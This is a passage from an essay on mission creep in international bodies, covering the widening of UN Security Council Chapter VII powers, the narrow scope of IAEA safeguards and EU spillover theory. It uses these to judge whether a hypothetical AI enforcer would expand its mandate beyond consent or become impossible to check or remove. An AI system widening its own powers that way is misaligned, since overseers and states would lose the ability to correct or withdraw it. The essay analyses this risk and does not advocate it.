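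The 41 regional bodies also include only two that no longer exist: Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc, and the first East African Community. Lenz and colleagues cite research linking deeper delegation to a lower chance of closing, which would mean that organisations that gain authority are more likely to survive and be counted. To extend the invented example, suppose the 100 institutions were only the survivors and 40 others had closed without expanding. The true rate would then be 30 in 140, or 21 per cent. The bias could also run the other way if some institutions closed because they overreached and provoked their members into leaving.

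Including idle organisations lowers the measured rate of expansion, but an institution that stays narrow because it barely functions is no model for an enforcer that has to work. Some of the organisations that hardly responded to COVID-19 may have been restrained, while others may have had too few people. An AI enforcer is unlikely to be short of capacity, so the more relevant rate is the one among active, well-resourced institutions, which is probably higher.

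### Which rate applies to an AI enforcer?

Anyone using these figures has to choose a *reference class*, the group of past cases from which to take a rate. Residents who wonder whether their guard will overstep would get different answers from looking at all employees, all guards, or guards who carry guns. Averaging all the cases together is also a choice of reference class. The 76 organisations in the 2019 book gained about 3.2 policy fields on average, but that figure describes neither type of organisation well.

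An AI enforcer with a short list of rules is, on paper, a task-specific organisation. Its likely membership, large and varied, also fits that type. Hooghe and colleagues found that states with little in common tend to cooperate through narrow agreements, and that the median task-specific organisation had 110 members while the median general-purpose one had ten. At the average rate, such an enforcer would probably add no new field in twenty years. One built to last indefinitely would have far more time to grow, though sixty years of data can't support a forecast over centuries. A single extra field would also matter much more for an institution able to disarm a state than for one that coordinates the post.

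The classification depends on how the founders word the purpose. *Institutional pioneers in world politics*, which sorts regional organisations in a similar way, classes the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries as having a fixed purpose, because its main aim is to coordinate its members' petroleum policies. It classes the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation as open-ended, because its aims include "peace, security and stability in the region" as well as economic, social and cultural development. The night-watchman post sums up its system's job as keeping the peace, which is closer to the Shanghai case even without the economic aims. A rule against building particular weapons is more like the petroleum case.

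The UN fits the pattern worst of all. It has a worldwide membership and an open contract, and the statistical model in the online appendix gives that combination a probability of only about 13 per cent. The UN's work is also the closest in the dataset to an AI enforcer's, since most of the other organisations have much gentler jobs and very few can authorise force against a state. A single case cannot establish a rate, but the history of the Security Council can at least show how a mandate to keep the peace grew in practice.

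## How did the UN Security Council's enforcement powers widen?

The UN Security Council can forbid every country to trade with a particular state, and it can authorise a war. Its founders allowed it to use either power only if it first finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. In 1945 people mostly associated these words with armies crossing borders. The wording has not changed, but the Council has since found threats to the peace in a white-minority government, a famine, a coup and an epidemic.

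### Articles 39, 41 and 42

Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out the Council's enforcement powers. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If there is, Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or diplomatic relations. Article 42 lets it use air, sea or land forces if it thinks those measures are inadequate. UN members have agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions.

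The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in a country's domestic affairs, except for enforcement under Chapter VII. Once the Council calls a civil war a threat to the peace, the government concerned can no longer use this bar to block enforcement. The Council's power to intervene in domestic affairs therefore depends largely on what counts as a threat.

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Bolivia and the Philippines wanted the UN Charter to list the acts that would count as aggression. The drafting committee refused because methods of war kept changing and an aggressor could exploit whatever the list left out. It also worried that a definition might force the Security Council to act prematurely. The committee left the Council to decide what counts as an act of aggression, a breach of the peace, or a "threat to the peace", the vaguest of the three terms.

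The founders relied on other limits instead. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. The Council was also supposed to have troops on call under special agreements with member states. Johnstone explains in *Revitalising UN Collective Security* that American and Soviet negotiators gave up on these agreements in 1947 and that no state ever signed one. The Council has had to rely on states to volunteer troops ever since.

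### Rhodesia and South Africa

In November 1965 the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence to avoid majority rule, but it hadn't invaded another country. According to *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report, Council members disagreed about whether to call the situation a threat to the peace, and some may have feared that the label would lead to mandatory sanctions and demands for force.

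In April 1966, Resolution 221 authorised Britain to stop tankers carrying oil to Mozambique for Rhodesia, by force if necessary. In December, Resolution 232 imposed the UN's first mandatory sanctions. The two resolutions helped establish that a threat to the peace could come from the way a government ruled its own territory.

The Council's standard phrase, "acting under Chapter VII", also came from the Rhodesia case. In 1968 five African and Asian states proposed a resolution that began with those words, which would have made a wider use of force possible. Britain proposed a narrower text confined to Articles 39 and 41. The compromise, Resolution 253, took most of its substance from the British draft but kept the five states' opening phrase. Security Council Report notes that many later resolutions copied it.

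In 1977 the Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa, its first mandatory sanctions against a UN member. It had condemned apartheid for years, but in Resolution 418 it identified South Africa's acquisition of arms as the threat to the peace. It thereby avoided finding that racial oppression alone was such a threat.

### Famine, war crimes and a coup

For most of the Cold War, rivalry between the permanent members kept these powers largely unused. The Council relied on Chapter VII in about two dozen resolutions before 1990, but by 1993 it was adopting about that many every year.

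Much of the new work concerned civil wars, which the Council had largely stayed out of during the Cold War. A speaker at an event held by the International Peace Institute (2010), a New York think tank, counted 44 civil wars between 1989 and 2006 and found that the Council had adopted 617 resolutions on 27 of them. *Just War or Just Peace?* (Chesterman, 2000), an Oxford thesis on humanitarian intervention, describes the "plasticity" of the circumstances in which the Council was prepared to act in the 1990s. Chesterman sorts the new kinds of threat it acted on into internal conflicts, humanitarian crises and disruptions of democracy.

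Somalia is the best-known humanitarian case. In December 1992, Resolution 794 authorised the American-led force that protected food deliveries there. The Council found that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" was itself a threat to international peace, although it could have pointed to refugees crossing into neighbouring countries. It also called the situation unique and the response exceptional, to reassure nervous members that they weren't setting a precedent.

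Five months later, in Resolution 827, the Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. By then few people doubted that the Yugoslav wars threatened the peace, so the resolution widened the Council's powers by adding a new instrument. Article 41 mentions trade, communications and diplomatic relations but not courts, and the Council could now put individuals on trial.

The next case was Haiti, where soldiers had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. Haiti was not in a civil war, but there was plenty of violence and many Haitians were fleeing by boat. In July 1994, Resolution 940 authorised states to use force to remove the military leaders and restore Aristide. It also allowed them to "establish and maintain a secure and stable environment", according to the partial text in The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site on the Council's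 practice. The Council again called the situation unique. Brazil and China abstained.

### Duties for every state

Until 2001, the Council had used Chapter VII to deal with particular conflicts, governments or groups. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. The resolution had no end date and did not define terrorism. Many of the duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified at the time. States normally choose whether to join a treaty, but the Council made much of this one's content binding on all states.

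The resolution also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which assesses each member state's counter-terrorism measures and has visited countries since 2005, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks. The Council's powers thus grew in depth as well as scope, because the committee examines a country's laws and institutions whether or not anyone suspects that country of supporting terrorists.

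In April 2004, Resolution 1540 similarly required states to pass laws and set up controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. States argued more openly this time. India and Pakistan objected to the Council legislating for the world. Security Council Report describes a public debate in which Brazil and Algeria questioned whether the resolution needed Chapter VII, while the American representative promised that it was "not about enforcement".

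The Council set up the committee overseeing Resolution 1540 for no more than two years. It has since renewed the committee six times, and the current mandate runs until November 2032. Each renewal was open and lawful, and preventing terrorists from getting nuclear weapons is a good reason to keep the committee going. Still, the committee has lasted far longer than the temporary body that anyone voting for it in 2004 was promised.

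### Libya and Ebola

In March 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel-held Libyan city of Benghazi. Resolution 1973 authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out an occupation force. Johnstone notes that Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Somalia had barely had a government in 1992, and Haiti's elected president had supported intervention, but in Libya the Council authorised force against a functioning government, without its consent, to protect the country's own people.

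The NATO air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi in October. Russia and China complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one for changing the government. NATO's defenders replied that civilians wouldn't be safe while Gaddafi's forces could still attack them. The resolution's wording gave this implied powers argument some support, since "all necessary measures" gives wide discretion to whoever decides what is necessary.

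In September 2014, the Council found in Resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. This wording is close to Article 39's, though the Council didn't cite Chapter VII. It can use Chapter VII powers without naming them, but here it imposed no sanctions, authorised no force, and mostly called on countries to send help and lift travel restrictions.

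The Council had accepted that a disease could be a threat to the peace without using the powers that normally go with such a finding. A later Council could cite the resolution to justify compulsory measures during an epidemic. But when COVID-19 killed far more people, members argued for months before saying, in July 2020, that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace. This weaker phrase comes from Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes.

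### Counting the resolutions

A UN chart, *Number of resolutions and resolutions under Chapter VII by year (1995-2024)*, lists 799 Chapter VII resolutions over thirty years. Grouped by period, they look like this:

| Period | Chapter VII resolutions | Average per year | Share of all resolutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1995–2000 | 85 | 14 | 23% |
| 2001–2007 | 208 | 30 | 45% |
| 2008–2020 | 402 | 31 | 52% |
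| 2021–2024 | 104 | 26 | 50% |

The Council's use of Chapter VII grew rapidly after 2000 and then levelled off at about half of all resolutions. The average number of Chapter VII resolutions per year has fallen recently, mostly because the Council has adopted fewer resolutions of any kind. It adopted 44 in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

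These numbers are a poor measure of how far the Council's powers have widened. The United Nations' *Highlights of Security Council Practice 2023* shows that Chapter VII resolutions that year mainly renewed sanctions, peacekeeping mandates and the authority of regional forces. A sanctions regime renewed every year adds ten resolutions in a decade without adding any new power, whereas Resolution 1373 counts only once. The numbers do show that the Council now routinely uses Chapter VII, which it rarely used before 1990.

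### What the veto has stopped

The veto has blocked some obvious next steps. In 2008, the Council considered sanctions after election violence in Zimbabwe. China and Russia vetoed them, denying that the situation threatened international peace, according to the UN's review of the year. The Council had approved an invasion in 1994 to restore Haiti's elected president, but that precedent didn't help supporters of much milder measures against Zimbabwe.

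In another example, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution in December 2021 asking the UN to make climate risks a central part of its work on preventing conflict. It didn't invoke Chapter VII. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained. Opponents feared that the Council would take over a subject they thought belonged in the UN climate negotiations, where every country has a seat.

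Opposition to the Council's work on climate and security has since grown. In August 2023 the United States joined a group of Council members who pledged to make the issue a priority. Security Council Report found that by 2025, under a new administration, the United States was opposing this work and often succeeded in getting the words "climate change" removed from texts. Because the limit on the Council's powers depends on the views of its five permanent members, it can shift when an election changes one of their governments.

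When Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011, Russia's ambassador explicitly linked the vote to NATO's campaign in Libya. The permanent members cast 17 vetoes between 2004 and 2013 and 42 between 2014 and 2023, according to the United Nations. Libya can't account for all of these, since many concerned Ukraine or the Palestinians, and Russia had its own reasons to protect the Syrian government. But the Council hasn't authorised a comparable campaign against a functioning government since Libya.

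The Security Council has kept authorising force where the people in charge agree, or where members who disagree abstain rather than vote against. In 2025 it approved a "Gang Suppression Force" for Haiti, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining. It also endorsed a transitional administration and an international force for Gaza, with China and Russia abstaining. Security Council Report notes that members had doubts about the composition and terms of both forces.

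The veto has two serious faults as a limit on mission creep. It can block the Council's original work as readily as its newer work, so when Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council could do very little about the sort of war its founders had in mind. It can also keep an old power in use, because a single permanent member can block every attempt to lift a measure that has no end date, a problem Chesterman discusses as the "reverse veto". The sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq for invading Kuwait in 1990 lasted until 2003, long after Iraq had been driven out, partly because the United States and Britain opposed lifting them.

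A permanent member can end a measure that has an expiry date by vetoing its renewal. The Council's sanctions on Mali needed regular renewal, and they ended in 2023 when Russia vetoed an extension. Resolution 1373 has no expiry date, so any one permanent member could preserve it indefinitely by vetoing any repeal.

### What the courts have stopped

No court has general authority to review the Council's decisions, so judges have had to consider them while deciding other questions. In 1995 Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first defendant at the Yugoslavia tribunal, argued that the Council had no right to create the tribunal. Its appeals judges agreed to consider the point, although the prosecution had argued that they couldn't.

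The judges held that the Council is bound by law and that its discretion under Article 39 must at least stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. But they rejected Tadić's challenge on every major point. They said that a threat to the peace is more a political concept than a legal one, and that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council could also set up a court. They also held that an internal war could count as a threat, because the Council had an established practice of treating such wars that way and UN members generally accepted it.

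That last argument relies on subsequent practice. The judges cited Somalia as one example, even though the Council had called it unique less than three years earlier. The ruling is important because it recognized limits on the Council's powers, but it has never stopped the Council from doing anything. The Council had also created the court that issued the ruling, and that court would have had to close if Tadić had won.

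Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had more success. In October 2001, a Council committee put him on its list of suspected supporters of Al-Qaida. States had to freeze his assets, though nobody had convicted him of anything or shown him the evidence. The European Union carried out the freeze through its own regulation, which Kadi challenged in the EU's courts.

In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because he had had no fair chance to defend himself. The EU froze his assets again after giving him a short summary of the reasons. In 2013 the Court ruled for him a second time, holding that the authorities needed evidence for at least one of their reasons. The judges stressed that they were reviewing an EU law and not the Council's decision, but in practice their rulings prevented European governments from carrying out that decision without a fair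 procedure.

In 2009 the Council responded to this kind of pressure by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests to come off the Al-Qaida list. From 2011, her recommendation to remove a name took effect unless the whole committee opposed it or a member referred the case to the Council. After applying to her, Kadi came off the list in 2012, before he won in court a second time.

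The United Nations reports that by the end of 2023, cases that went through the Ombudsperson had led to the removal of 65 people and 28 entities, while 29 listings remained, a removal rate of about three-quarters. Her office still covers only one group of sanctions. People on most other UN sanctions lists have to use the Focal Point, a more basic office that passes requests to the committees. There, 34 people and entities came off and 78 stayed on, a removal rate of about 30 per cent. The gap suggests that independent review is worth having, but it doesn't prove that the Ombudsperson made the difference, because the lists cover different people.

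Kadi won partly because the Council can't freeze a bank account by itself. It relied on European officials, whose actions European judges can review. An AI enforcer that could act directly would be much harder to check in this way.

### Deliberate choice or accumulated precedent?

One explanation is that the permanent members widened the Council's powers on purpose. Each of them could have vetoed any of these resolutions, and they often argued about the wording for weeks, so they very likely understood what they were voting for. They had also announced the change in January 1992, when the Council first met at the level of heads of state and government. Its members declared then that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability had become a source of threats to peace and security.

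The alternative explanation is that the vague wording of Article 39 let each decision make the next one easier, so the Council ended up with powers nobody had chosen as a whole. The history of the phrase "acting under Chapter VII" fits this well, as does the way Somalia went from a unique case to evidence of settled practice. Members could limit what they approved at the time, but they couldn't control how later diplomats and judges would use those decisions.

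I̶f precedent were doing most of the work, though, we would expect similar cases to get similar treatment, and they often didn't.

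## Why have IAEA safeguards stayed comparatively narrow?

The states that wrote the rules for nuclear inspections in the early 1970s were far more specific than the founders of the UN, who left "threat to the peace" undefined. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, which is much the same thing they checked fifty years ago. Their mandate has grown almost entirely in depth, through much more intrusive methods.

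Only *safeguards*, the Agency's term for its verification work, have stayed comparatively narrow. The IAEA as a whole never had a narrow mandate. Under its Statute, which took effect in 1957, it also promotes nuclear energy for "peace, health and prosperity", and its staff help countries with cancer treatment and reactor safety. It has also built up a programme on nuclear terrorism since the attacks of 11 September 2001, which it says turned states' attention to the subject. Measuring the whole Agency would therefore show more growth than measuring safeguards alone.

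### Counting uranium and plutonium

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Each of these states signs its own agreement with the IAEA, modelled on the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Under this model, safeguards on nuclear material serve "the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" into bombs.

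The method is a kind of stocktake. A government declares its nuclear material and describes the facilities that hold it. It divides those facilities into zones and reports what enters, leaves and stays in each one. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, measure some of the material, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the inspectors find 89.5 kg, the missing half kilogram is "material unaccounted for". Small gaps are normal because measurements are imprecise and material gets stuck in pipes.

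The IAEA plans its checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors also have to notice a diversion in time. The Agency estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts would take seven to ten days, while low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months, so the metal needs more frequent checks.

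The model agreement limits inspectors in surprising detail. They may ask only for the minimum information they need, and a country can reject any individual inspector. They may go only to agreed "strategic points" on routine visits. They may spend at most one-sixth of a person-year annually on routine inspections of a reactor, or about two months of one inspector's time. A country may even take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, as long as it tells the Agency and promises not to make bombs with it.

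### From declared sites to hidden ones

Iraq had an agreement of this kind, and inspectors had found no diversion there. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly, but they had gone only to the agreed points in the declared buildings. Thome (1992), who served on the team that inspected Iraq after the war, wrote that the Agency had known little beyond what it learned twice a year. Critics asked why nobody had made spot checks elsewhere. One writer replied in a later IAEA account that inspectors "are not international police" and can't search places without authority.

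A stocktake can show that a country's declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the Agency's governing bodies (the 35-state Board of Governors and the General Conference of all members) reaffirmed several times between 1991 and 1993 that inspectors had to verify both correctness and completeness.

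Brazil disputed this. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) records that Brazil told the Board the decisions had concerned only two particular countries and that a safeguards agreement was "not subject to evolution". In Brazil's view, if the Agency wanted states to accept more, it should ask them to sign something new. Brazil was right that nobody had amended the agreements. But the model agreement already covered "all" nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, which is hard to read as excluding material the country fails to declare. The power to look for undeclared material is close to the modest kind of implied power that Judge Hackworth accepted in 1949, because it follows from a duty stated in the text.

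North Korea soon showed that the duty meant little without access. Inspectors found inconsistencies suggesting that the country had undeclared plutonium, and they asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, but North Korea refused. In February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection, a procedure in the model agreement for going beyond the usual places. North Korea refused that too, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

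Meanwhile, the Agency's staff had started work on stronger safeguards. They sorted their ideas into measures that existing agreements allowed and measures that needed new authority from states. The second group led to the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must give inspectors more information and access to more places. For example, INFCIRC/153 exempts uranium mines from safeguards, but the protocol requires states to report on them. Each state decides whether to adopt the protocol. By the IAEA's count, 136 have brought it into force, more than two-thirds of the states with safeguards agreements.

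### The state-level concept

The Agency next changed how it decided where to look. It had used a fixed checklist for each type of facility, so similar reactors in different countries got similar inspections. Under the *state-level concept*, analysts consider a country's nuclear activities as a whole, work out the plausible ways it could get enough material for one bomb, and concentrate on those.

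The Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, had used the term since 2004. By 2014 it had tailored its approach for 53 countries, all of which had adopted the Additional Protocol and satisfied the Agency that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. It planned to extend the concept to all other countries, and in 2012 the General Conference asked for an explanation. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, described the response to the resulting report as "decidedly vitriolic", and some states used the occasion to attack measures from the early 1990s. Confusion was part of the trouble. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) described how the Agency kept renaming its reforms and had to clarify whether its deep investigation of Iran was a trial run for routine practice elsewhere.

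The Secretariat gave a longer reply in August 2014, after six technical meetings with member states. In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), it promised that the concept would not create new rights or obligations or reinterpret existing ones. The Agency couldn't use the concept to gain the Additional Protocol's access in countries that hadn't adopted the protocol. It would treat countries differently only on the basis of six listed factors, such as their technical capabilities. The Secretariat also had a practical reason for the change, since the Agency's resources hadn't kept pace with its work. In five years, nuclear material under safeguards had risen by 14 per cent and the Agency had taken on 136 more facilities and other locations.

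Russia welcomed these promises but thought they left too much to the Secretariat's judgement. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) argued that the old checklists had resisted political pressure because they left inspectors so little choice. He pointed out that two of the six factors, a country's cooperation and the Agency's experience there, depended on the Secretariat's opinion. He also worried about information from third parties, since intelligence services might pass on false allegations or use the inspectors to check their own secret reports. He wanted the Agency to disclose the origin of any outside information it used and to defend that information before the Board.

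Russia had little to fear for itself, because the Agency applies safeguards only at selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. Russia had also annexed Crimea that spring and was quarrelling with the West about much else. But Berdennikov's objection still has force. The Agency gains no new right when it starts to concentrate its checks on one state, yet that state would notice a big difference. Even *IAEA Safeguards*, a joint paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and other Russian and American experts, found that the concept had made it harder for the Agency to reach its conclusions.

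States won back some control in September 2014, when the General Conference resolved that each country must agree to the practical arrangements for any new measures on its territory. Berdennikov called this "a serious improvement".

The Additional Protocol easily counts as legitimate under the four-question test, because every state that has it openly agreed to it. The Board approved the search for undeclared material over Brazil's objections, while the Secretariat asked the Board only to "take note" of the state-level concept. The purpose was the same in both cases, and the member states could still restrict either. But the concept's safeguards came late, since the Secretariat wrote most of its detailed assurances ten years after it started using the term. Both the search and the concept look like legitimate adaptation, though the concept was drifting towards mission creep until the members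 demanded an explanation.

### Four explanations for the stable scope

Safeguards may have stayed narrow partly because inspectors can measure their subject, nuclear material. The IMF could connect gender to economic stability through a series of plausible steps, but it is much harder to present a coup or a famine as a discrepancy in a plutonium account.

The IAEA has been cautious about extending safeguards even to materials similar to those it already covers. Neptunium, a metal found in spent reactor fuel, could also be used in a bomb. In 1999 the Board judged that neptunium posed a much lower risk than uranium or plutonium, and set up a monitoring scheme through voluntary exchanges of letters instead of adding the metal to safeguards. The IAEA wrote to 39 states about neptunium and a related metal, americium.

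Measurement does less to settle how hard inspectors should look for something that may not exist. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012) accused the Agency of going beyond its authority in Iran, where it was looking for undeclared activities as well as checking declared material. A paper from the Hudson Institute found such legal attacks unpersuasive. Both sides could agree on the weight of Iran's declared uranium and still disagree about whether the Agency had exceeded its authority.

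The need for each state's consent is probably at least as important. Both the Agency and the country concerned must approve any amendment to a safeguards agreement, so a majority can't impose new inspection rights on an unwilling member. The Security Council, by contrast, gave every country new duties in a single vote after 11 September. Requiring consent also means that gaps in the safeguards take decades to close. Some countries with very little nuclear material have old protocols that exempt them from most checks, and the Agency can only urge them to accept stricter terms. By September 2023, revised protocols were in force for 78 countries, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), but the General Conference was still appealing to the rest.

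The Board's control over money and referrals explains less. The Board proposes the budget, which the General Conference approves, and decides whether to report a country to the Security Council. Governments can use these powers to supervise the inspectors, but the IMF also has a board of member states, and that board approved the Fund's wider work. Tight budgets make new subjects hard for the Agency to afford, but they also gave the Secretariat a reason to adopt the state-level concept.

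The last explanation is that the Agency has no force of its own. It can't break down a door, fine a government or bomb an enrichment plant. Lacking force limits the damage an institution can do if it goes too far, but doesn't keep it on one subject. The IMF couldn't force countries to follow most of its advice on gender, which probably made the work easier for its members to approve. Narrow organisations also tend to add few new fields whether or not they are weak, so the Agency's stable scope isn't very unusual and doesn't need a special cause.

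### Iran since 2025

Iran has tested the Agency for more than twenty years. The Board first referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, after the Agency had investigated for over three years, and the Council later adopted six resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). A 2015 agreement limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent but later collapsed. The Agency estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That would contain up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

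On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The inspectors have still not seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

Some inspectors returned to undamaged Iranian sites later in 2025, as TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* reported, but they couldn't visit the bombed ones. A second war began in February 2026. In September, inspectors entered the Bushehr power plant, and the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. On 13 November, the Agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared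 material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Five days later, Agency head Rafael Grossi was still asking for gradual steps that would let the inspectors return. Iran had told the Agency that inspections couldn't resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

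The Agency stuck closely to its mandate. Its November finding was about what it could verify, not whether Iran had diverted anything. But the inspectorate's narrow role didn't remove the demand for more forceful action, which Israel and the United States took without the Security Council's authorisation. Iranian officials accused the Agency of helping to provide the pretext. Whether or not that accusation was fair, Berdennikov was right that allegations about nuclear weapons can involve "issues of war and peace", even when the body investigating them has no weapons.

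### The missions to Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has stretched the Agency's work in a different direction. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe, in March 2022. An IAEA team arrived that September, and some of its members stayed. The Agency later stationed staff at Ukraine's other nuclear plants. Much of their work concerns safety rather than diverted uranium. They report on shelling, cooling water, the condition of plant workers and the power supply, because even a reactor that has shut down needs electricity to cool its fuel. In late 2025, Grossi reported that repairs to two power lines had restored outside electricity to Zaporizhzhia after a month without it.

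Monitoring nuclear plants in a war zone has expanded the Agency's role, but it grew out of older work on nuclear safety, and Ukraine wanted the missions. The staff there can observe and advise but can't give either army orders. The Agency has also generally avoided saying who shelled the plant, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gained authority in 2018 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks.

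Even routine safeguards have been hard to keep separate from the conflict. The Agency had to list a small training reactor in Sevastopol, Crimea, under some country. Russia objected when a draft report covering 2014 listed it under Ukraine, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia wants IAEA to recognise Crimea's legal status*. The Agency had no mandate to decide who owned Crimea, but it couldn't list the reactor without appearing to take a side. In November 2026, Grossi was still briefing the Board on nuclear safety, security and safeguards in "conflict-affected regions".

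### Well designed, or just weak?

The closest thing to a strong nuclear inspectorate was the one in Iraq after 1991. The Security Council ordered Iraq to open its sites and told the IAEA to remove or take control of any material that could be used in nuclear weapons. The Agency gained far deeper powers within months, yet it kept to nuclear matters. This suggests that an inspectorate with a clearly defined subject can keep to it even when it has force behind it, though the evidence comes from only one country, which had just been defeated in war.

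A separate UN commission dealt with Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, and its record is less comforting. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. The commission's mandate hadn't changed, but its access was so valuable that a powerful member state used it for another purpose.

The design of safeguards therefore partly explains why their scope has stayed narrow. The IAEA's weakness better explains why deeper inspections have done so little harm, and why safeguards failed in North Korea and have stalled in Iran. It may also explain why so many governments agreed to deeper inspections, since they knew they could still keep inspectors out. An AI enforcer could have an equally measurable list of banned materials, and its founders could require each country's consent to new intrusions. But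 if the enforcer were strong enough to stop a war, a country that regretted its consent might be unable to make the enforcer leave.

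## How did the European Union gain powers its treaties did not spell out?

The European Union can't amend its own treaties, because every member state has to ratify a change. This should give each one much the same protection as a country has when new nuclear inspections require its consent. The treaties also include a *principle of conferral*, under which the EU has only the powers its members have given it. Yet the EU and its predecessors have expanded from four policy fields to 24.

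Much of this growth happened openly, as governments added new subjects to the treaties in 1986, 1992 and several times since. But the amendments often came late. The treaties first mentioned the environment in 1986, after the European Community (the EU's predecessor) had been passing environmental laws for over a decade. Political scientists have long argued about what drove this growth, while lawyers have mostly asked how it could be legal.

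### Three kinds of spillover

In 1951 six countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority, the European Coal and Steel Community. Six years later they agreed to create the European Economic Community (EEC), a common market for nearly everything. The political scientist Ernst Haas argued in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) that the narrow organisation had led to the broad one. The central idea of his theory, which became known as *neofunctionalism*, is *spillover*: integrating one field creates pressure to integrate a neighbouring one. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) describes three versions of spillover.

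*Functional spillover* happens because industries depend on each other. Governments integrate one sector, discover that it can't work properly while a related sector stays under national control, and then integrate that sector too to protect their gains. For example, coal and steel are heavy, so a common market in them isn't much use if each country's railways overcharge for foreign freight. That puts pressure on governments to agree on transport rules as well.

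*Political spillover* depends on people changing their minds. Companies, trade unions and parties start to deal with European institutions, and if they benefit, they press their governments for more integration. West Germany's Social Democrats voted against the coal and steel treaty but voted for the EEC five years later. Leon Lindberg, who studied the EEC's early years, paid more attention to civil servants. Thousands of them met in EEC committees, and he thought this would get them into the habit of looking for joint solutions.

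*Cultivated spillover* is spillover that the organisation's own staff bring about, above all those of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The Commission builds contacts with officials and interest groups, and assembles packages in which every government gives something up and gets something back. In 1965, for example, it proposed a package that tied the farm funding France wanted to new powers for itself and the European Parliament. President Charles de Gaulle responded by keeping French ministers away from meetings for about seven months.

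The Commission came out of that crisis weaker, according to *Theorizing the European Union* (Pollack, 2005). Governments also kept deciding by unanimity, although the EEC was due to start using majority votes in 1966. Haas had expected integration to continue more or less automatically, but by the mid-1970s he was calling his own theory obsolete.

### Did governments choose each step?

Andrew Moravcsik, a prominent critic of neofunctionalism, thinks governments were in charge nearly all along. In his account, *liberal intergovernmentalism*, governments first work out what they want, mostly in response to economic interests at home. They then bargain, and the result depends on their relative bargaining power. They hand some authority to bodies such as the Commission so that none of them can easily break the deal.

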